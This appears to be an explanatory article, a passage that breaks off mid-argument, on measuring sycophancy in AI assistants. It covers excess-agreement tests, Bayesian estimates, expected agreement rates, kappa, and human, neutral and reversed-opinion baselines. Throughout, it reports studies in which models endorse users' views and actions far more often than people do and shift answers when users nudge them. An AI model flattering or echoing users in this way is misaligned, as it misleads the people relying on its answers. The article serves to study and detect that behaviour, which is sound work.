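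A set of experiments can also fail the test when the researchers appear to have reported everything. Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl published seven experiments on whether walking through a virtual doorway weakens the influence of an earlier number on people's estimates. They had preregistered all seven, filing their plans before collecting data, and all seven succeeded. Francis calculated a p-value of 1.1%. The researchers replied that they had reported every preregistered study and repeated the finding with a larger sample.

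Schimmack used p-curve to estimate the average power of the seven experiments at 13%, with an upper limit of 57%. Even at 57% power, all seven would succeed only about 2% of the time. Schimmack notes that Francis's result doesn't prove questionable practices and that chance remains possible. A low p-value means the results fit poorly with the assumptions behind the calculation, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In a test of an AI assistant, the wrong assumption may be the expected agreement rate.

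### When the worst cases pass

Reviewers of a research literature might use the test to discard suspicious articles before averaging the rest. Vandekerckhove, Guan and Styrcula (2013) simulated this in *The consistency test may be too weak to be useful*. They generated 50,000 articles, typically with about seven studies each, and hid every non-significant result. With the usual 10% cutoff, the test removed about 4% of studies when the true effect was medium-sized and far fewer when it was zero. The average effect in the remaining studies was about as inflated as before.

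Raising the cutoff to 80%, which removes all but the most consistent-looking articles, inflated the average even more. When there was no true effect, the test discarded three-quarters of the published studies, but mainly those that exaggerated the least. The articles with the largest exaggerations also had the highest estimated power, so their unbroken success looked normal.

Francis replied that the simulation assumed every article was biased, so even a perfect filter would leave nothing to average. He reports that filtering does help in his own simulations, where some articles are unbiased. That answers the general claim that filtering is useless, but the worst exaggerations are still the hardest to detect.

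An independent expected agreement rate removes this weakness, but using another sycophantic assistant as the baseline brings it back. Suppose one assistant agrees 95% of the time and its sycophantic predecessor agreed 93% of the time, while another agrees 85% of the time and its honest predecessor agreed 75% of the time. The first assistant would look better, despite being more sycophantic, because its apparent excess is two points rather than ten.

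### Deciding what counts

Van Boxtel and Koch defend an article that Francis criticized. It reported that people can see two competing interpretations of an image alternate even when the two do not overlap in space. Francis estimated the chances of success of its four experiments as 0.52, 0.57, 0.65 and 0.36. Multiplied together, these give an estimated chance of 0.071 that all four would succeed, which is below the 10% cutoff.

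Van Boxtel and Koch argue that the fourth experiment was exploratory and did not test the main claim. Without it, the product of the experiments' chances of success is 0.19. They also object that Francis required eight tests in the first experiment to come out as predicted, when only two were relevant to the main claim. Counting only those two raises that experiment's chance of success to 0.95 and the product for the three experiments to 0.35. They found that similar choices could affect 34 of the 44 articles in Francis's audit, but they did not check whether other choices would have changed the results.

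Francis generally answers such objections by saying that he takes the relevant tests from what the original authors state in the title, abstract and text. This rule is reasonable, and van Boxtel and Koch admit that they had not labelled the fourth experiment as exploratory. Their reanalysis also gives only weak evidence that the article is unbiased. Three experiments with 50% power each would all succeed 12.5% of the time, which is above the test's 10% cutoff, so a typical set of three can't fail it.

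Testers of AI assistants have even more freedom, because they decide what counts as agreement. In twenty exchanges, an assistant might clearly endorse the user's view in seventeen, say "good point, but it depends" in two, and disagree in one. If the tester counts the two hedged answers as agreement, the total is 19 and the p-value is 2.4%; otherwise, they are 17 and 22.5%. Testers should therefore write the counting rule before they read the answers, and they must use the same rule to get the expected agreement rate.

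### How unanimous support can lower confidence

Unlike a p-value, Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a process is free of faults, but it requires an estimate of how likely a fault was beforehand. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses Bayesian analysis to show that additional support for a claim can make the claim less believable when the process that produces the evidence might have a hidden fault.

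One example from Gunn and colleagues is a police line-up, in which each witness tries to pick out the culprit from six people. Experiments suggest that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. Gunn and colleagues also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In that case, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

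If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and n witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is

P(guilty) = (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ)

The numerator covers the cases where the suspect is guilty, whether the line-up is fair or biased. The denominator adds the same two cases for an innocent suspect. The table compares the results with those for a line-up that is certain to be fair.

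| Witnesses, all identifying the suspect | Probability of guilt, line-up certainly fair | Probability of guilt, 1% chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% |

If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, the probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses all identify the suspect, and it never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect only about 0.14% of the time in a fair line-up, but 35% of the time in a biased one. Ten unanimous identifications therefore make bias the more likely explanation. Identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards the original 50%.

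Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously voted to convict. The exact percentages depend on their model's simplifying assumptions that bias affects every witness equally and that witnesses are otherwise independent. The decline itself requires only that unanimity be much more likely under a hidden fault than under guilt.

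### An assistant that may be echoing its users

The same method can estimate the probability that an assistant simply echoes its users. Suppose that, before seeing any exchanges, a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant always agrees. Otherwise, it is honest and agrees 75% of the time. After n agreements in n exchanges, the probability that it always agrees is

P(echo) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75ⁿ)

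This gives a probability that the assistant is not honest of about 18% after five agreements, 48% after ten and 94% after twenty. The probability that it is honest after twenty agreements is therefore 6%, much higher than the p-value of 0.3%, because the tester initially thought honesty was much more likely than dishonesty.

A long run of agreement should also make users less confident in the assistant's latest answer. Suppose users' views are correct 75% of the time, and an honest assistant agrees with exactly the correct ones. After one agreement, the probability that the user's view is correct is 98%. After the assistant agrees with twenty different views in a row, the probability that the twentieth is correct is only 76%, so its agreement is almost no evidence beyond the original 75%. A real honest assistant would make mistakes, so its first agreement would be weaker evidence than in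 this example.

A single disagreement would rule out an assistant that always agrees, but a mostly sycophantic assistant might still disagree occasionally. If a sycophantic assistant agrees 98% of the time, 19 agreements out of 20 raise the probability that the assistant is sycophantic from 5% to 40%, and 20 out of 20 raise it to 92%.

The result also depends on the tester's initial estimate of the probability that the assistant always agrees. Twenty straight agreements raise a 1% estimate to 76% and a 20% estimate to 99%. The rate at which an honest assistant would agree with these users has a larger effect. If that rate is 95%, twenty straight agreements raise a 5% estimate to only 13%.

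## How often an honest assistant should agree

The 75% honest rate in the earlier examples is an assumption. To test a real assistant, a tester has to estimate the rate for that assistant's users and questions. If the questions have right answers, the tester can calculate the rate from how often the assistant is right on its own and how often the users are right.

### From studies to exchanges

The table shows how each part of the excess-success test applies to an assistant. Most of the formulas below come from research on how often people and AI systems make the same mistakes.

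| Test of a set of studies | Test of an assistant |
|---|---|
| A study | An exchange in which the user states or implies a view |
| A significant result | Agreement |
| The study's power | The chance that an honest assistant would agree in that exchange |
| The expected number of significant results | The sum of those chances over all the exchanges |
| Effect size and number of participants, which determine power | The accuracy of the assistant and of the users, which determine the chance of honest agreement |
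| Null hypothesis: the researchers reported every study and analysed it as planned | Null hypothesis: the assistant's answer does not depend on what the user wants |

The null hypothesis changes the most when a test for too many successful studies is applied to an assistant's agreement with its users. Studies often show too many successes because the failures went unpublished. A developer's logs can include every exchange, in which case no disagreements are missing. If complete logs show too much agreement, either the assistant's answers are biased towards its users' views or the expected rate is wrong. Researchers outside the company often have only the conversations that users chose to share, so missing disagreements could still explain the excess.

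The null hypothesis is that the assistant's chance of giving each possible answer to a question does not depend on the user's view. If it tells 80% of users who think a contract clause is enforceable that they are right, it should tell 80% of users who think the clause is unenforceable that they are wrong. This is slightly too strict, because a user's opinion can be evidence that should affect an honest assistant's answer.

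### Calculating the rate from accuracies

Let a be the assistant's accuracy when it answers without knowing the user's view, and u the share of users' stated views that are correct. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so the assistant and the user agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement rate is

au + (1 − a)(1 − u)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to compare image-recognition programs with people. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its users are right 70% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.63 (both right) + 0.03 (both wrong), or 66%.

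The expected rate depends more on the users' accuracy than on the assistant's. It rises by four points if the users are really right 75% of the time, but by only two if the assistant is really right 95% of the time. The relevant figure is the accuracy of the views that users state in these exchanges. People who volunteer a view may know more about the subject than people who simply ask, so using a general survey of users' knowledge could make the expected rate too low.

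With more than two options, the assistant and the user can both be wrong and still disagree. If each of them spreads their errors evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, the expected rate is

au + (1 − a)(1 − u) / (k − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses this version to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the expected agreement rate in the running example is 64% instead of 66%.

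In practice, errors cluster on the most tempting wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly. Language models also tend to choose the same wrong options as people. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), models that answered incorrectly picked the students' most common wrong answer 52% to 59% of the time.

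Clustering has little effect in the running example, because the assistant and the user are both wrong only 3% of the time. It matters more on hard questions. If the assistant is right 60% of the time and the user 40%, the expected agreement rate is 32% when errors are spread evenly over three wrong options. The rate is 38% if they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as the models did.

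Neither formula works for questions of taste or politics, because their answers can't be scored for accuracy. For those questions, the baseline has to come from people's answers or from prompts that leave out or reverse the user's opinion.

### Easy and hard questions

For a single question, the yes/no formula follows from the null hypothesis that the assistant's answer is independent of the user's view. The main exception is when something in the conversation misleads both the user and the assistant, such as an article containing an error, which the user has read and pasted in.

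Averages over many questions are a different matter. Suppose half of the questions are easy for everyone and half are hard.

| Questions | Assistant right | Users right | Honest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard half | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| All | 90% | 70% | 72% |

The average accuracies are the same as before, but an honest assistant now agrees 72% of the time instead of 66%. The assistant and the users are right on the same easy questions, so they agree more often without either influencing the other.

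*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives an exact expression for this gap. If aᵢ and uᵢ are the accuracies on question i, then

expected agreement = au + (1 − a)(1 − u) + 2 Cov(aᵢ, uᵢ)

where a and u are now averages over all the questions. The covariance, Cov, is the average of the products aᵢuᵢ minus the product of the averages. Here it is 0.66 − 0.63, or 0.03, and doubling it gives the missing six points.

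The covariance can also be negative. If the assistant is right 100% of the time on questions where users are right 40% of the time, and 80% of the time on questions where users are always right, the averages are still 90% and 70%, but the expected agreement rate falls to 60%. A tester who assumed independence would expect too much agreement and could miss sycophancy.

### The agreement ceiling

A tester who knows only the average accuracies can still set limits on honest agreement. Out of 100 questions, the assistant is right on 90 and the users on 70. Even if the users' 70 correct answers all fall among the assistant's 90, the assistant is right and the users are wrong on the other 20. They have to disagree on those 20, so they can agree on at most 80. In general, the agreement ceiling is

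1 − |a − u|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The ceiling applies with any number of options, because two parties can't give the same answer if one is right and the other is wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann derive it together with a minimum for yes/no questions, |a + u − 1|, which is 60% in this example.

Now suppose the assistant agrees with its users in 90% of a large number of logged exchanges. The users are still right 70% of the time, so the assistant's accuracy can differ from theirs by at most ten points, which makes it 80% at most. The same assistant is right 90% of the time on its own, so seeing users' views has lowered its accuracy by at least ten points, however much its errors overlap with theirs. This conclusion requires the tester to measure the assistant's accuracy on its own with the same questions, because the users' questions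 may simply be harder for it.

The ceiling is most useful when the assistant is much more accurate than its users. If both are right about 65% of the time, the ceiling is close to 100% and rules out almost nothing. If the assistant is right 99% of the time and the users 70%, an honest assistant agrees with them between 69% and 71% of the time. The range is narrow because the assistant makes so few errors that their overlap with the users' errors hardly matters. As assistants become more accurate on factual questions, the honest rate of agreement approaches the users' accuracy, which makes testing easier.

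### How much people and AI systems share errors

For assistants that still make a fair number of mistakes, the tester needs to know how much the errors overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions only the people were right, on 15.5% only Sonnet was right, and on the remaining 71.8% both were right or both were wrong.

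If errors were independent, that last figure would have been about 54%, so the usual formula would be off by 18 points. This is an upper estimate of the formula's error in a typical test, for two reasons. Shi and colleagues pooled eight datasets of differing difficulty, which has the same effect as mixing easy and hard questions. And when a question has more than two options, a person and a model that are both wrong may give different wrong answers.

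Other comparisons give similar results, with exceptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people and language models make positively correlated errors when they forecast events and the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. *HUME* (2025), which covers tasks such as judging how similar two texts are, reports a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores across 19 combinations of task and language.

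Stronger models may share fewer of people's difficulties. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles that three people had also judged. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small open model, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people got wrong, so its honest answers should match a mistaken user's much less often.

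The overlap can even be negative. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between people's and models' accuracy across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled to count objects and read text in images. Its questions were written to make models fail, so this is probably an extreme case. In two of their experiments, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found almost no overlap beyond chance between people and the image-recognition programs of 2020. A tester therefore has to measure the overlap for the particular assistant and type of question.

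If the tester can estimate the correlation ρ between the assistant's and the users' errors, the expected rate on yes/no questions is

au + (1 − a)(1 − u) + 2ρ √( a(1 − a) u(1 − u) )

This extends a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) for the chance that two AI models both accept the same false claim. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between people's and models' errors. A correlation of 0.4 would raise the expected agreement rate in the running example to 77%, not far below the ceiling.

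The table shows what each assumption implies for an assistant that is right 90% of the time on its own and has agreed with its users in 18 of 20 exchanges. The users are right 70% of the time, and the questions were drawn at random from a large pool.

| Assumption about errors | Expected agreement rate | Estimated excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 60% | 30 points | 0.4% |
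| Independent | 66% | 24 points | 1.5% |
| Half the questions easy, half hard | 72% | 18 points | 5.3% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 77% | 13 points | 13% |
| As much overlap as possible | 80% | 10 points | 21% |

A tester who assumes independence would flag this assistant at the 5% cutoff, but one who allows for easy and hard questions would not. Using the ceiling as the expected rate best avoids false alarms, but it will miss moderate sycophancy.

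Accuracy figures for each question are better than any of these assumptions. Suppose the tester knows that ten of the twenty questions were easy. An honest assistant would agree on all ten, so those agreements carry no information. The other eight agreements came from the ten hard questions, on which an honest assistant agrees 44% of the time. The chance of eight or more agreements on those questions is 2.4%, so the probability for the same 18 agreements is now below the cutoff.

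### Users who have already asked an AI

Some users ask another AI system before forming their views. Their errors will then resemble an AI's errors, so an honest assistant will agree with them more often.

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people who had seen three answers suggested by Sonnet. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On questions that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy was about seven points higher with help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of questions on which they and Sonnet were both right or both wrong works out at 82%, up from 72%. People who follow an AI's suggestions would produce this pattern, although Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to show cause and effect. In a chat log, the assistant would seem to have become ten points more agreeable.

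Getting the earlier advice from a different company's model may not help much. Goel and colleagues developed a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which compares two models' agreement with the agreement their accuracies alone would produce. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even between models with different developers and designs.

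Those models are now old, but newer evidence also shows a large overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, though, at least one model was right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana examined 15 open models, using simple classifiers to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Errors were positively correlated between models in at least 89% of comparisons. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. Correlation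 accounts for only part of the shared error, and the rest comes from how often each model is wrong.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but this method could prove only 2% to 11%. It always misses errors when both models consistently hold the same false belief.

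These results mean that an honest assistant can agree very often with users who repeat another model's answers. If that model and the assistant are each right 90% of the time, an honest assistant could agree with these users 80% to 100% of the time. Agreement of 95% would then not show whether the assistant is sycophantic. Testers should count such users separately if they can identify them.

### Chance-corrected agreement

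Researchers who compare two judges usually summarise agreement with kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. If P₀ is the observed agreement rate and Pₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Cohen calculated the chance level from how often each judge gives each answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the same formula to whether each party is right or wrong. CAPA, a further variant, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

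The kappa formula, with the honest rate in place of chance, can estimate how often an assistant simply repeats the user's view. Suppose it does so in a share c of exchanges and answers honestly in the rest. If honest answers agree with the user at rate e, the observed agreement rate is c + (1 − c)e, so c = (observed − e) / (1 − e). With 90% observed agreement, c is 71% if the honest rate is 66%, 64% if it is 72%, and 50% if it is at the ceiling of 80%. These shares are much larger than the 10 to 24 points by which observed agreement exceeds the honest rate, because repeating the user's view changes nothing when the honest answer would have agreed anyway.

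Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They showed that kappa equals the probability of copying when both parties have the same distribution of answers, and worked out a correction for when they do not. The correction matters here because standard kappa takes both parties' accuracy from the exchanges being tested. An assistant that copies its users 71% of the time is only 76% accurate in those exchanges. Using that figure gives an expected agreement rate of 60% instead of 66%, and a kappa of 0.75 instead of 0.71. The tester should instead use the assistant's accuracy measured when it answers alone.

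Kappa can also be low when raters usually agree, if one answer dominates. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed answers from an Icelandic information service. When two experts checked the same answer for made-up content, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, yet kappa was negative. Nearly all the verdicts were "none found", so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

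For instance, suppose that two reviewers each pass 87% of answers and never reject the same one. They agree 74% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is 77%, so kappa is −0.15. Einarsson and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and would give about 0.66 for the same verdicts. The low kappa is still a warning that the reviewers never agree on which answers to reject, and either number alone would be misleading.

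Chat logs can easily have this problem, for example if nearly every user asks the assistant to confirm something true. Klein and colleagues show that if one party is always right, the version of kappa based on right and wrong answers is zero whatever the other party does. Testers should therefore report the observed and expected rates alongside any kappa, and look separately at exchanges where the user is wrong.

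### When the expected rate is wrong

In a study for the FBI, the Ames Laboratory sent firearms examiners sets of bullets and asked whether they came from the same gun. It later resent some of the sets without telling the examiners. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reports that when the bullets came from different guns, examiners gave the same verdict both times in only 64.7% of cases. Two examiners who compared the same set gave the same verdict in about 31%.

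The laboratory nevertheless concluded that the examiners were highly consistent, because their observed agreement exceeded their expected agreement. For bullets from different guns, observed agreement averaged 63.4% across examiners, and expected agreement averaged 55.8%. But examiners would reach the expected rate by assigning verdicts at random in their usual proportions, without looking at the bullets. Cohen called it trivial to show that judges agree more often than that. Dorfman and Valliant suggest that evidence used in criminal trials should have a kappa of at least 0.8. Pooling all the verdicts on bullets from different guns gives a kappa of about 0.51.

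A sycophancy test that used the same expected rate would make the opposite mistake and flag honest assistants as sycophantic. If the assistant and its users each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. The honest assistant in the running example agrees 66% to 72% of the time because it and its users both know something about the subject.

A subtle calculation error can also make an expected rate wrong. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, a study of which sentences models and readers pick out of a document, describes two such errors in its earlier versions. The study calculates the expected overlap between two selections by replacing each chosen sentence with a random one of similar position and length. One error was in the first version, which added up the probabilities incorrectly and overestimated the expected overlap by about one sentence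 for a pair of models, so every excess looked too small.

The other error came from drawing each replacement separately. Two chosen sentences could then get the same replacement, which shrank the random selection. A procedure that took the start of each document kept only 79% of its sentences, compared with about 92% for the models. The smaller selections overlapped less, so the expected rate was too low, especially for procedures that chose sentences close together. Some pairs of old, unrelated algorithms seemed to agree more than two human readers do. This would have wrongly suggested that any two algorithms agree and that language models are not unusual.

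The researchers noticed the problem because their method showed a clear excess of agreement between selecting the start of each document and selecting at random, when the true excess had to be zero. After they corrected the method, every comparison with a random selection came within 0.6 percentage points of zero. Testers of assistants can run a similar check by comparing users' views with answers the assistant gave without seeing those views. If the calculation still shows an excess, the expected rate is wrong.

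## Comparing agreement with people, neutral prompts and reversed opinions

In November 2025, the Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating links to them. ChatGPT began its responses with a form of "yes" ten times as often as with a form of "no", according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports about 17,500 agreeing answers and takes them as evidence of major sycophancy problems. That may be right, but the count comes without an expected agreement rate to compare it with.

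Ten agreements for every disagreement is an agreement rate of 91%. If users' claims were right 91% of the time, an assistant that never made a mistake would produce the same ratio. Some responses that open with "yes" may not be agreeing with a claim, since "Yes, here is a shorter version" answers a request. Assistants can also disagree without starting with "no", for example with "not quite" or "actually". If every agreement starts with a form of "yes" but only a third of disagreements start with a form of "no", a ratio of ten to one corresponds to an agreement rate of 77% (10 out of 13). People may also prefer to share conversations in which the assistant agreed with them, which would raise the ratio.

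A tester can get an expected agreement rate without accuracy figures by asking people the same questions, or by asking the assistant again with the user's opinion removed or reversed.

### What people answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. It measured the action endorsement rate, which is the share of endorsements among answers that clearly endorse or reject something the user has done or plans to do.

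| Questions | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to readers | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature | no figure | 47% |

News reports disagree about the size of the gap. Scientific American wrote that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, while The Decoder describes the models as 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same study, give the counts that settle it. People endorsed the user's action in 369 of the 943 answers that took a side, or 39.1%. The models' rates ran from 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. The gap is therefore about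 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A model that was 49% more likely than people to endorse the user would have a rate of only 58%, far below all 11. (The published abstract gives the gap as 49, and the results section as 48.)

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether answers that take no explicit side are counted. Such answers made up between 57% and 86% of the models' responses to the requests for advice, and 68.5% of the people's. When they are included, people endorse the user in 12% of answers and the models in 25%, a gap of 13 points, and two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorse users about as often as people do. The difference in open criticism is larger, with people rejecting the user's action in 19% of answers and the models in about 3%.

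Leaving out the neutral answers may also hide some sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. But there was a practical reason to do so: two annotators agreed only 49% of the time when they sorted answers into four categories, including neutral and implicit endorsement. They agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer explicitly endorsed or rejected the action.

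People and models also took sides on different questions. If people tend to take a side when someone has behaved badly, and models when someone has behaved well, part of the gap comes from this difference in questions. A tester can avoid this by comparing people and models only on questions where both took a side.

The 51% result on Reddit posts needs careful interpretation because the human rate it is compared with is 0% by construction. The posts come from a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose top comment blamed the writer. A new group of readers would side with some of the writers. If they did so in 15% of cases, for example, the excess would be 36 points rather than 51. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold up when they use the judgments of paid online workers instead.

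An assistant that answered at random would also side with these writers half the time. To tell leniency from poor judgment, a tester needs to know how often the assistant sides with writers whom readers judged not to be at fault. An assistant answering at random would side with half of those writers too, while a lenient one would side with nearly all of them.

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between March and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

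### Whether people are the right standard

*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a July 2026 letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, questioned the human baseline. Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, and that people are also likely to be sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, so any single human baseline is imperfect. The researchers chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as external and objective. They say it is an open question whether a comparison with friends or relatives would widen or narrow the gap.

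The sources of the human answers partly support Meng's objection. About 61% of the advice questions come from a Reddit forum for practical tips, about a third come from one on relationships, and only 39 of the 3,027 come from newspaper-style advice columns. For most of the Reddit questions, the human answer is the comment with the most votes. Voters may like bluntness more than the person who asked does, so the typical commenter might endorse the user more than 39% of the time.

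However, the baseline would have to be far too low to explain the results. Mistral-7B, the least agreeable of the 11 models, endorsed the user's actions in 331 (77%) of the 429 answers in which it took a side. At a 5% cutoff, that record is suspicious unless an honest adviser would endorse at least 74% of the same actions, nearly twice the commenters' rate. For the most agreeable models, an honest adviser would have to endorse more than 90%.

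A deeper problem is that people's answers show how often people agree, which may not be how often an honest assistant should. An honest assistant should endorse more often than people do if people are too harsh on strangers. If people are too kind, as Meng suspects, an assistant could match their rate exactly and still be sycophantic.

### Removing the opinion

A neutral prompt asks the assistant the same question without the user's view. The tester then compares the neutral answers with the users' stated views. Suppose the assistant agrees with the user in 82 of 100 exchanges, and its neutral answers match the user's view in 70. The expected agreement rate is 70%, and the excess is 12 percentage points.

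Unlike accuracy-based rates, neutral prompts do not require the tester to estimate how much the assistant's errors overlap with the users', because the neutral answers already reflect any overlap.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used this comparison to select science questions, keeping only those that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly when the user stated a wrong opinion. They also added a control without any opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two answer options. If the correct answer, helium, moves from option D to option B, the model should change its answer from D to B. A tester who looked only at the letters would mistake this for a change of mind.

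Many real messages have no neutral version. If someone writes that their landlord is a bully and asks what to do, removing the opinion also removes facts the assistant needs. Answers to neutral prompts may be sycophantic too. An assistant that praises every poem will do so whether or not the user says the poem is good, so the comparison will show no excess agreement.

### Reversing the opinion

Another approach is to compare two opposite opinions with each other. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, appended a short statement to each prompt that nudged the model towards one answer or away from it. Everything else stayed the same, so a systematic difference between the two sets of answers must come from the nudge. If P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives a chosen reference answer when nudged towards it, and P₋ is the share when nudged away from it, the score is

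S = log₁₀( (P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ) )

where τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudges made no difference overall, and a score of 1 means the model gave the reference answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. A negative score means the model tended to move away from the user's opinion.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. The comparison doesn't require right answers, and no judge had to interpret the replies because the models were restricted to a single word or letter.

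| Task | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
| Choose the better of two answers | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
| Answer a yes/no debate question | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

A score of 0.52 corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3, and 0.13 to a ratio of about 1.3. Scores were generally higher when the user sounded certain than when the user said something like "I think maybe", and commands had the most consistent effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on the debate questions, scoring −0.35 when the user sounded certain.

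Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked poorly, and some became more sycophantic. Most scores moved close to zero when the models were asked to work through what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score, already below zero, fell further, so testers should check for too little agreement as well as too much.

The log ratio makes these scores hard to compare, because the same ten-point difference can produce very different scores. If a model gives the reference answer 90% of the time when nudged towards it and 80% when nudged away, the score is 0.05. If the tester had chosen the other answer as the reference, the same replies would give rates of 20% and 10% and a score of 0.30.

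Very high scores depend on τ. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came when the user firmly told it which of two answers to choose. The formula gives that score if the model picks the reference answer about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. If τ were 0.01 instead of one millionth, the score would be about 2. The user's influence is extreme in either case, but a single score as high as 5.97 can dominate an average, so testers should report the two underlying rates.

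### A reversal test with 200 questions

The same design gives a simple significance test. In an invented example, a tester asks an assistant 200 yes/no questions, each in two separate conversations. The user says the answer is yes in one conversation and no in the other.

| Answer when the user says yes | Answer when the user says no | What the assistant did | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Agreed both times | 30 |
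| No | Yes | Disagreed both times | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Agreed once | 90 |
| No | No | Agreed once | 74 |

An assistant that gives the same answer both times must agree with one user and disagree with the other. The 164 questions in the last two rows therefore show no influence in either direction.

The other 36 answers changed, but that alone does not show sycophancy, because an assistant's answers can vary at random. Let q be the probability that the assistant says yes to a question. If the user's opinion has no influence, q is the same in both conversations. The assistant agrees with the user both times if it says yes and then no, which has probability q(1 − q). It disagrees both times if it says no and then yes, which has probability (1 − q)q, the same number. This holds for any q, so the assistant's accuracy and the difficulty of the questions do not matter.

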